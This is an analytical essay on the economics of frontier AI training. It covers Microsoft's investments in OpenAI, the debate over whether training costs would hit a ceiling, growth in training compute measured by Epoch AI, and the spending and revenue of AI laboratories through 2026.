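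$1,000 million − $600 million + $250 million = $650 million.

If Microsoft had given $400 million in cash and $600 million in credits, its net cost would have been the same $650 million ($400 million plus $250 million). Cash was better for OpenAI, which could decide how to divide the money between staff and computing. Cash also made Azure's sales look better, since Microsoft could count the purchases as revenue from a prominent customer.

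*Free Rent*, a later article by McLaughlin and Holmes for the technology site The Information, reported that the deal had looked like it won Azure a big customer, but that OpenAI had barely generated revenue for Azure since. If so, OpenAI was probably getting much of its computing free or at a deep discount, as it had in 2016. Altman could still have been right that the $1 billion itself was cash, in which case Microsoft's contribution was worth more than the headline figure because it also included cheap computing. The judge's summary of the contracts does not settle the matter, because it gives neither a price for the computing nor a schedule for paying the $1 billion.

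Microsoft could easily afford the investment in either form. It held more than $100 billion in cash when the deal was announced (Fortune, 2019), so the whole sum was less than 1 percent of its reserves.

### OpenAI's spending plans and the first supercomputer

Brockman expected OpenAI to spend the $1 billion within five years, and possibly much faster. Spread evenly over five years, that is $200 million a year, about as much as DeepMind spent in 2018 on everything except staff. But OpenAI expected its costs to rise. If its spending doubled each year, it could spend at most $32 million in the first year to make the $1 billion last five years. More than half of the total would then be spent in the fifth year.

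Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already talking about much larger sums. At the October conference he said that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". For comparison, Vanian noted that the charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion every year. That is $46 billion in a decade, so Altman's statement, taken literally, meant far more than the $10 billion of hardware that Sutskever had thought sufficient in 2017. Altman made the remark offhand to an audience that included investors, and he gave no calculation. Still, it shows that he was planning to raise enough for many nine-figure experiments two months before Pesenti said nobody could afford one.

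Much of the hardware would not appear in OpenAI's accounts. According to GeekWire, the two companies built their first AI supercomputer within six months of the deal, and Microsoft announced it in 2020. Microsoft had earlier taken about as long to train BERT-Large. Scott's claim that an ambitious customer would force Azure to improve therefore looks sound, although Microsoft was also spending far more on the problem by then.

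The arrangement also let OpenAI train on a cluster without first paying its full price. Microsoft built the supercomputer within Azure as part of its own capital expenditure. It took the risk that the machine would stand idle or become outdated, and in return it had a customer committed to using Azure.

OpenAI used the supercomputer to train GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In September 2020, news reports said Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which was presumably the one model covered by the 2019 agreement. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. OpenAI remained tied to Azure for years. Under an agreement amended in 2026, described in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI may offer its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to its technology, which runs until 2032, is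 no longer exclusive.

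## What each reading of the cost trend implied

Pesenti and OpenAI's leaders both thought that larger training runs still brought gains, but that existing AI research budgets could not keep up with the tenfold trend. Pesenti concluded that the growth had to slow, while OpenAI concluded that it needed richer backers. Altman told *Wired* in 2019 that the money OpenAI needed was "much more gigantic than I originally thought" (Kahn, 2020, *Inside big tech’s quest for human-level A.I*).

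The two readings differ on what determines a research budget. On the fixed-budget reading, a company's research budget grows slowly, and experiments have to fit within it. Pesenti's claim that there is a ceiling depends on this reading. On the expected-return reading, the budget depends on how much people expect to earn, so a promising result can attract more money than any research department ever had. OpenAI designed its capped-profit company on that assumption.

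### Two conditions for a training run

A training run takes place only if some payer meets both of these conditions:

1. The payer has the money, or can raise it, before the run has earned anything.
2. The run's expected value to that payer is greater than its cost.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If a run either succeeds or earns nothing, the second condition is

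chance of success × value of success to the payer > cost.

For the payer, only the value it keeps counts, and that may be far less than what the world gains. Brockman told Congress in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018) that AGI might create as much value as "100 Microsofts or more", and that beyond some point the returns should not belong to a small group. An investor whose returns are capped can count only what falls under the cap. A company may keep even less if competitors can quickly copy its model.

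An organisation can have the money for larger training runs without expecting them to be worthwhile, and vice versa. In early 2018 Microsoft had the money for OpenAI's Dota project but did not expect an adequate return. OpenAI expected a great deal from larger runs but could not raise enough in donations. Microsoft's 2019 investment gave OpenAI money to pay for them.

The fixed-budget reading treats the first condition as separate from the second. This is realistic for a laboratory inside a large company, where someone else sets the annual budget, but less so for a company that can sell shares in its future profits, because investors who expect a good return will supply the money.

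### How long $1 billion would last

Suppose a laboratory has $1 billion and spends it only on one leading run a year. The first run costs $5 million, and each later run costs ten times as much as the one before.

| Run | Cost | Total spent | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5 million | $5 million | $995 million |
| Second | $50 million | $55 million | $945 million |
| Third | $500 million | $555 million | $445 million |
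| Fourth | $5 billion | | not enough |

The laboratory can't pay for the fourth run, although it has spent only a little over half its money. It still couldn't pay if hardware price-performance doubled every two and a half years. The first three runs would then cost about $330 million in total, but the fourth would cost $2.2 billion. The example leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which would use up the money sooner.

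Microsoft's investment could not sustain tenfold growth for long, and OpenAI would have had to raise about ten times as much new money each year as the year before. At that rate, each run costs about nine times as much as all the earlier ones together, so even a much larger fund lasts only slightly longer. The $46 billion implied by Altman's remark about nonprofits would pay for the fourth run but not for the fifth, which would cost $50 billion.

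If costs only double each year, the same $1 billion pays for seven runs, which cost $635 million in total. The sixth costs $160 million and the seventh $320 million, both above the $100 million that Pesenti thought nobody could afford. One investment of this size was therefore enough to exceed his limit, though it was far too small to keep costs growing tenfold each year.

### What each reading predicted

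Neither side published a list of predictions, but several follow from the two readings.

| | Fixed budgets | Budgets that follow expected returns |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | Slows to perhaps 1.7-fold a year | Stays fast while results attract money, then slows |
| Cost of the largest run | Below $100 million until about 2030 | Passes $100 million and possibly $1 billion |
| Source of funds | Companies' research budgets | Outside investors and cloud companies' capital expenditure |
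| Competitors | Many laboratories can stay near the front | Only those with access to billions can lead |
| Pressure to sell products | Indirect | Strong, and rising with each round of funding |

Once the cost of a run has reached the budget, compute can grow only if the budget grows or a dollar buys more compute. If budgets grow by 30 percent a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, compute grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year (1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 1.7). The 2030 date is based on the same 30 percent budget growth, starting from $5 million.

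Even on the expected-return reading, tenfold annual growth could not last long. At that rate, a run that cost $5 million in 2019 would cost $500 billion in 2024, half of OpenAI's estimate of the world's annual spending on computing hardware. Expected returns would have to rise just as steeply to justify the cost. The growth-rate claim is therefore true on both readings, but they differ on when growth would slow and conflict on the ceiling claim.

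Brockman spoke of a continuing trend, but he thought only that "substantial increases in compute each year" were possible for at least five more years, and these need not be tenfold. He based this on the more than 45 start-ups OpenAI was tracking that were building new AI computers, and on researchers learning to use more machines at once. He did not say who would pay for these machines.

The prediction about competitors is the least certain. When the largest runs cost tens of millions of dollars, any company with a research budget of several hundred million can take part, and falling prices help those who start late. If prices fall 1.3-fold a year, a run that costs $50 million today will cost about $13 million in five years. In January 2020, Kahn counted two advanced AI laboratories each at Microsoft and Alphabet, one each at Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu, and smaller ones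 at companies such as Uber and Salesforce. If a leading run cost $1 billion, most of these laboratories would drop out unless they found outside money. But a visible success could also persuade more investors to back a rival, so higher costs wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of laboratories.

Pressure to sell products follows more directly, because investors want evidence of future earnings before they put in more money. OpenAI had no plans for commercial products when it announced the capped-profit company in March 2019. In February 2021, while negotiating Microsoft's second investment, Altman wrote in an email reported by GeekWire that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, OpenAI had a revenue target of $100 million. Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents, wrote in her notes that people inside the company mentioned this goal most. Altman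 had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. The target was only 1 percent of that sum, so the revenue mattered mainly as evidence that customers would pay.

### The odds at which Microsoft's investment broke even

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and could receive at most $20 billion of OpenAI's profits. Suppose that it would get either the full $20 billion or nothing. If the timing of the payment and all other income are ignored, the investment breaks even when

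chance of full payout × $20 billion = $1 billion,

which gives a chance of 5 percent. Waiting for the money raises the figure. An investor who wants 10 percent a year and expects to wait ten years needs about a 13 percent chance, because $1 billion would have to grow to $2.6 billion on average.

Income from Azure lowers it in two ways. Part of the $1 billion would come back as cloud purchases whether or not OpenAI succeeded. If OpenAI succeeded, it would also buy far more computing, and Hood expected this revenue to exceed the capped return. She gave no profit margin in the published email. The table uses 58 percent, the margin implied by the 2016 discount deal, only as an illustration, and its sales figures are invented.

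| Income counted | Net amount at risk | Gain if OpenAI succeeds | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped payout only | $1 billion | $20 billion | 5 percent |
| Also $600 million of Azure purchases in any case | $650 million | $20 billion | 3.3 percent |
| Also $34 billion of further Azure sales after success | $650 million | $40 billion | 1.6 percent |

With a margin of 20 percent instead of 58, the last figure would be 3.3 percent. On any of these assumptions, the figure is small enough that Microsoft could have thought OpenAI would almost certainly fail and still have had a good reason to invest.

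### What the investment shows about belief

Microsoft's leaders could have invested the $1 billion without believing in AGI, or even in OpenAI's plan to get there with ever larger neural networks. At a 5 percent chance of success, the investment could break even on average even though an investor would expect to lose the money nineteen times out of twenty.

The return cap makes the investment better evidence of belief in success. Without it, an investor hoping for $1 trillion could justify investing $1 billion on a one-in-a-thousand chance, but a $20 billion cap raises the minimum chance to 5 percent. However, Microsoft could still gain from an enormous success through Azure's sales, which were not capped.

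Competition can justify investing in research that has no chance of success, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business to rivals. Suppose Microsoft has a 10 percent chance of losing cloud business worth $10 billion in profit if it doesn't invest, and that investing removes the risk. That protection is worth $1 billion in expected profit, even if OpenAI's research fails.

Microsoft did have motives of this kind. Its executives feared falling behind Google and did not want to lose OpenAI to Amazon. In a memo asking the board for the money, Scott wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, GeekWire reported.

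In 2020 several people outside the company suspected that AGI was not the main point. Kahn wrote that the largest technology companies could not risk falling behind in the race, even if nobody ever won it. David Smith, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that a company seen as a leader in AI finds it easier to sell cloud services and recruit engineers. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI company called Pathmind, called Google's purchase of DeepMind, for a reported $650 million, the best marketing money it had ever spent. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who believed in AGI but thought it was very far away, said that companies like Alphabet and Microsoft cared mostly about better tools for specific jobs, such as spotting credit card fraud. The terms of the deal fit this view, since any AGI would belong to OpenAI's nonprofit.

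Microsoft's leaders, Nadella and Scott, had come to think OpenAI's language models were more promising than the alternatives. But the investment by itself shows only that they valued its combined benefits at more than $1 billion.

Their later decisions are more informative. Microsoft could receive at most six times its 2021 investment of $2 billion, so on the payout alone it needed a 17 percent chance of success to break even. According to GeekWire, Nadella wrote in April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion more, that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had been Microsoft's much larger partner in the early years of the personal computer. The comparison makes sense only if Nadella thought OpenAI had a real chance of becoming enormous.

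A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. That was the sum of the three caps ($20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion), the most the terms allowed before the last cap began to rise, so the figure does not show that Microsoft was confident of earning it. A 14 percent chance of that return would have been enough to break even on the whole $13 billion. Nadella testified in 2026 that the return could just as easily have been zero, though he had a reason to stress the risk because his company was being sued over its gains.

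### What the warnings show about belief

People who warned about costs had interests too, and making a public statement risks much less than investing. Pesenti ran a department that had to justify its computing to the rest of Facebook. By saying that nobody could afford a $100 million experiment, he also made Facebook's decision not to attempt one look unavoidable. But a manager who wants a bigger budget might just as easily complain in public that compute is running short. His position is therefore a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show which way he was likely to exaggerate.

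IBM and Intel were selling replacements for existing hardware, so they could gain from alarm about it. A limit on customers' spending would not have benefited them, and their executives did not predict one. Carey Kloss's doubts about continued scaling deserve more weight than most of the warnings because they did not help Intel sell chips.

OpenAI's optimism needs the same scrutiny. Soon after Brockman's testimony, OpenAI would ask investors for billions, and a forecast of rapid progress would help it raise the money. Zachary Lipton, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, accused OpenAI of "aggressive press manipulation" to raise money. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this to Kahn and said people should judge the company by the impact of its work.

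Some of OpenAI's critics also had a stake in the argument. Gary Marcus, by then chief executive of the start-up Robust AI, told Kahn that people who expected common sense to emerge from larger networks were ascribing "the quality of magic" to deep learning. Ben Recht asked whether OpenAI had "never heard of the law of diminishing returns". If Recht was right, the value of each larger run would rise much more slowly than its cost, and the second condition would fail even for a company with unlimited money. His argument for a limit is better than Pesenti's, which relied on what people could afford. Whether it was correct depended on how much models improved as they grew, and in January 2020 nobody had tried one a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

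### The argument that large companies could already afford much more

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could learn some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Two writers cited it to argue that the largest companies could already afford far bigger training runs.

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, defined an overhang as a period in which people can already build very powerful AI but have not realised it. By Jones's figures, GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. A $1 billion training run would have taken 2.5 percent of one company's combined spending on the two. Waymo, Alphabet's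 self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought was further from the market. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months.

The first condition was therefore easy to meet, but Jones listed several other things that might stop such a run:

- OpenAI's research suggested that the steady improvement with scale would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 had used 3,640, so a run a hundred times larger would go far past that point. Jones suspected that the limit came from testing the models on short passages.
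- Connecting 500,000 chips is much harder than connecting 500, and new methods might take more than a few months to develop.
- The chips for GPT-3 amounted to about 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a quarter. A hundredfold increase would take a full quarter's output for one company, and several companies could not all do it at once.
- Trained models have no patent protection. If many companies built them, competition could drive profits towards zero.

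Jones did not expect competition to matter much while there was so much human work to replace. Competition is still the most serious objection, because it reduces the value that the payer keeps. In the discussion below the essay, one reader asked whether Google might be right to hold back, since competitors would catch up eventually. Someone replied that there was at least a 30 percent chance Google was right, but that it would be mad not to bet $1 billion on the other 70 percent when the prize was a trillion-dollar technology. If the winner keeps the whole trillion, the bet breaks even with a 0.1 percent chance of success. It needs a 10 percent chance if competition leaves the winner with only 1 percent of that value, or $10 billion.

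Another reader doubted that many people at Google could approve even $15 million, and thought at least one of them would have to believe in a large market for the model. It would probably cost far more to run than Gmail's sentence-completion system, for little extra accuracy. The reply was that a better machine-readable summary of each web page and advertisement could be worth billions to Google's search business. Both points concern the second condition, not whether Google had the money.

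The other writer was Gwern Branwen, who publishes long research essays on a personal website. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which Branwen began in May 2020 and has revised since, is named for the idea that simple neural networks become steadily more intelligent as people train them with more data and compute. GPT-3 was expensive for machine learning but cheap for a scientific, commercial or military project, and it used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Branwen thought that models with trillions of parameters might need budgets of $10 million to $100 million, and that a hundredfold increase over GPT-3 would cost at most 1 percent of what the Manhattan Project did.

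Branwen thought competitors had not done this because of their beliefs. They had the chips and the staff, he argued, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". In his account, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea. DeepMind expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, with the right algorithm for each part, and could take its time because Google funded it. OpenAI had no such backer and could not have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own method, so it made what Branwen called a "startup-like bet" on scale and had to change its corporate form to pay for it.

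This explanation has the same weakness as inferring Microsoft's beliefs from its investment. Google could have believed that scaling worked and still held back if it expected competitors to copy the result or saw no product that would repay the cost. OpenAI had much less to lose, so it could reasonably have invested in scaling with less confidence. Branwen knew the laboratories' published work well, but inferred their private views partly from researchers' comments on Twitter.

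Branwen also gave reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Training might need more text than exists, or models might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. Branwen had expected the gains to start tailing off at around 100 billion parameters, but changed position when GPT-3 went well past that size and the gains showed no sign of slowing. This was evidence against Recht's objection, but only for models up to GPT-3's size.

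The two writers disagreed about what would happen next. Branwen thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race, and noted in October 2020 that no other model had come near GPT-3. Nine months after publishing the overhang essay, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and conceded that a hundredfold increase looked very unlikely on the essay's predicted timescale. Jones still thought companies could afford vastly larger projects, but wrote that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought".

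## What happened to compute growth and training budgets after 2019

Budgets grew, though more slowly than Jones had expected. Since 2019, the compute used in the largest training runs has risen four- to fivefold a year, about half the earlier rate. The cost of the most expensive runs rose from a few million dollars to several hundred million over the same period.

### The measured growth rate

Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI examined models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth appears as a straight line, so a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. Epoch AI fitted lines with and without a bend to the data and to 1,000 random resamples of it, and the line with a bend fitted better every time. Epoch AI's best estimate is that the bend came at the start of 2018 and that compute then grew 4.2-fold a year (90 percent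 confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9).

The date of the slowdown is less certain than the slowdown itself, and could lie anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI's estimate of the later growth rate leaves out AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, which it considers outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI also tried fitting lines with a sudden jump. The highest upper limit for growth from any version was about sixfold, so the data rule out continued tenfold growth.

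Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments could grow quickly because they used little of the hardware researchers already had, but that experiments beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> operations needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. The runs of 2019 fit this explanation, since T5 used 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations and occupied half of a Google supercomputer.

The most recent figure is slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4, a 2025 language model from Musk's company xAI, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 15,000 times as much as T5, or 5.3-fold growth a year. Measured from AlphaGo Zero, the increase is only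 3,100-fold in nearly eight years, or 2.8-fold a year. Growth of tenfold a year over that period would have multiplied compute more than 50 million times.

### The Georgetown projection of 2022

Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated Pesenti's claim that compute could not keep growing tenfold a year, and supported it with detailed arithmetic. Their paper, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has the same title as OpenAI's post, *AI and Compute*. They extended OpenAI's trend and priced compute at $450 per petaflop/s-day, the cost of renting Google's TPUs if the chips always ran at full speed.

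| Date | Projected cost of the largest run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than US national output | |

Assuming that compute would get cheaper hardly changed the result. The cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 if the amount of compute a dollar bought doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

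Growth in training compute had already slowed by the time GPT-3 came out. They wrote that the old doubling time had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but that doesn't seem to fit their own numbers. The trend predicted a run of 20,000 petaflop/s-days by GPT-3's release, and GPT-3 used 3,640. It also predicted a run of a million by the end of 2021. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 used about 230,000 in March 2023 and Google's Gemini Ultra about 580,000 that December, so the largest runs reached a million at least two years late.

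Lohn and Musser were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on more compute, and advised governments to invest in talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on computing. Algorithms did improve, but the compute used to train the largest language models kept growing about fivefold each year. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models in the decade ending in 2024 to greater scale.

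Lohn and Musser called $450 million a large price for one run but "not unobtainable", and pointed out that governments had paid far more for scientific projects. They did not repeat Pesenti's claim about a ceiling.

### What the largest runs cost

Few developers publish what they spend, so most figures are outside estimates. Fortune (2024) reported that the cloud company Lambda put the cost of training GPT-3 at more than $4.6 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated the training costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by adding the chips' loss of value to the cost of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour.

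| Model | Release | Operations | Estimated cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $4.6 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $40 million |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $30 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $490 million |

Gemini Ultra used more compute than GPT-4 but cost less, partly because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Both cost estimates would roughly double if they were based on rental prices.

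When costs reached nine figures depends on what counts as an experiment. GPT-4's final run cost less than $100 million by either method. But Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost of developing the model, including earlier experiments and failed attempts, was $90 million, and staff and electricity brought the total above $100 million. Fortune reported that Altman also put the cost of training it at "more than" $100 million. Pesenti was talking about experiments, so GPT-4 is the best candidate for the first counterexample to his claim, a little over three years after he made it. Individual runs probably passed $100 million in 2024, and Grok 4 cost far more than that.

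No public estimate of the cost of a single training run has reached $1 billion. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database. As of July 2026, the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The database covers only some models, and companies can train models without announcing them. If costs kept growing at the rates measured so far, a $1 billion run would have followed Grok 4 within seven to ten months, so one may well have happened by late 2026.

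In August 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI employees, forecast that models would cost more than $1 billion to train in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion by 2025. Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4 and projected a cost of $1 billion by the start of 2027.

### Why costs grew more slowly than tenfold

Most of the difference comes from compute itself, which grew about fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Chips also became better value. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, so

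growth in cost ≈ 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4,

close to its own estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. The improvement came in bursts. Value for money barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Cottier and colleagues' lower figure of 2.4-fold a year covers 2016 to 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. It includes models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost they estimated because Google doesn't sell them. Without those models, the rate is about 2.9-fold a year.

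Developers also trained for longer. According to Epoch AI, training time for the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Training for longer reduces the number of chips a company needs at once, and so the money it has to find in advance. The run itself costs about the same, since a thousand chips working for two months lose about as much value as two thousand working for one. The upfront saving matters because the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the final run.

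The earlier calculation for a $5 million experiment at the end of 2019 can be redone with measured growth rates. The cost must grow 20-fold to reach $100 million, which takes log 20 ÷ log *g* years, where *g* is the yearly growth factor.

| Yearly growth in cost | Passes $100 million | Passes $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0-fold (low end of Cottier and colleagues' range) | spring 2024 | summer 2027 |
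| 2.4-fold (their central estimate) | spring 2023 | early 2026 |
| 2.9-fold (high end) | autumn 2022 | end of 2024 |
| 3.5-fold (Epoch AI, 2026) | spring 2022 | spring 2024 |
| Tenfold | spring 2021 | spring 2022 |

The central estimate falls within a few months of GPT-4's release. The match is partly luck, because $5 million was a round figure for a whole experiment, while the growth rates describe final training runs. Still, costs passed Pesenti's ceiling only about two years later than they would have without the slowdown in growth.

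### Research budgets and capital expenditure

The final training run accounts for a small part of what a laboratory spends on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models.

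The share was also low at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their research compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimate it at about 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai. With only three companies and wide margins of error, they draw no firm conclusion about why the shares differ.

If an experiment includes all the research behind a model, some experiments have very probably cost more than $1 billion, which would contradict even Pesenti's claim about ten figures. The $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024 covered several models, only a few of them large, but nobody outside the company can confidently divide the total between them.

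| Type of spending | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | Grok 4, released in 2025 | $490 million |
| A laboratory's research compute for a year | OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion |
| All of a laboratory's compute for a year, including running finished models | OpenAI, 2026 (expected) | $50 billion |
| A large company's capital expenditure for a year | Meta, 2026 (forecast) | $135 billion to $145 billion |

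The $50 billion figure comes from Brockman's testimony, which Epoch AI cites, and is about three times what OpenAI spent in 2025. Capital expenditure is even larger because it covers data centres and chips that last for years and serve many purposes. News reports about "AI spending" often refer to capital expenditure, which is a poor measure of the cost of any particular model.

### Who paid

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI still owned hardly any AI hardware in 2024 and rented its compute from cloud companies. Microsoft therefore supported GPT-4 both as an investor and as the owner of the machines. It agreed to invest $10 billion only two months before GPT-4 came out, so its earlier investment must have paid for much of the work.

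Those investments have done very well on paper. After OpenAI's conversion to ordinary shares in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AI Learning Hub. If that valuation includes the new money, and Microsoft neither bought shares in the round nor sold any, its stake is worth about

0.27 × ($852 billion − $122 billion) ≈ $197 billion,

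or 15 times the $13 billion it agreed to invest. Other share issues since the conversion would reduce the figure somewhat. Under the old return caps, Microsoft could have received at most $92 billion before the last cap began to rise. The conversion therefore mattered to Microsoft, although the caps limited future payments while the $197 billion is only what the shares would be worth at a price investors paid in a private sale.

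The $122 billion round was more than twice the $46 billion implied by Altman's 2019 remark about nonprofits. OpenAI needed the money because it still loses money. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times that of a year earlier, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). At that rate of loss, the $122 billion would last eleven quarters.

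Meta, formerly Facebook, has funded its spending mainly from its advertising business. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) reported that the company expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, including some lease payments. That is about seven times the entire yearly research budget that Carey gave for Amazon or Google in 2018. At that rate, Meta would spend $100 million, Pesenti's ceiling for one experiment, about every six hours, though not all of it on AI.

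The expense of AI now shows in Meta's results. Meta (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 its revenue rose 26 percent to $64.6 billion, but its costs rose 68 percent and its operating profit fell 37 percent to $13 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $2.12 billion. Legal settlements also contributed, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

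### Whether the spending can continue

The evidence for Pesenti's warning now comes from the finances of whole companies. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and investors covered the difference. Even the largest cloud companies are running short of spare cash. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put their capital expenditure at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* showed that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and the software company Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once it does, they will have to use savings, borrow or find outside investors.

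Anthropic is closer to breaking even. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of only $567 million, Dina reports. But the filing for its planned stock market listing also showed large commitments to buy compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlights $441 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The commitments equal six and a half to twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, depending on which figure is right.

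Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic must pay for this compute while its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, its profit margins would fall sharply. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. That is a large reserve, but it is mostly investors' money and would cover only a fraction of the commitments.

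The main reply is that revenue has grown at least as fast as spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. Their combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

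The change is clearest at Anthropic. Projections for 2025, which Epoch AI took from The Information, put its spending on training compute at $4.1 billion and its revenue at $4.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than 60 percent of the company's revenue.

OpenAI's position is also improving, though from a much worse starting point. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue grew 49 percent and its costs, on the same adjusted basis, grew about 24 percent. If both rates continued, revenue would catch up with costs after about four more quarters. But one quarter is a poor basis for a forecast. Revenue had grown only 18 percent in the quarter before, and if it returned to that rate while costs kept rising 24 percent, the losses would keep growing.

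Revenue growth may not last either. According to You and Bye, the acceleration in 2026 may have been a single jump, caused by programming agents becoming good enough for wide use. ChatGPT produced a similar jump in 2023, after which OpenAI's growth slowed to threefold. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 but 47 percent in the third. Even 47 percent a quarter is more than fourfold a year, though, slightly faster than the fourfold yearly growth in its compute spending.

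Revenue growth faces the same arithmetic limit that ruled out tenfold growth in compute. You and Bye calculate that if the revenue of the leading laboratories kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, though they don't offer this as a forecast. If revenue growth slows before then, growth in compute spending will have to slow too, or investors will have to cover a widening gap between spending and revenue.

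The supply of compute may become a limit before money does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The leading laboratories have expanded faster than the world's total supply of compute because other users still hold much of it. Once the laboratories use most of it, their growth will depend on chip production, and the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and the largest could reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer but the other trends continued, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.
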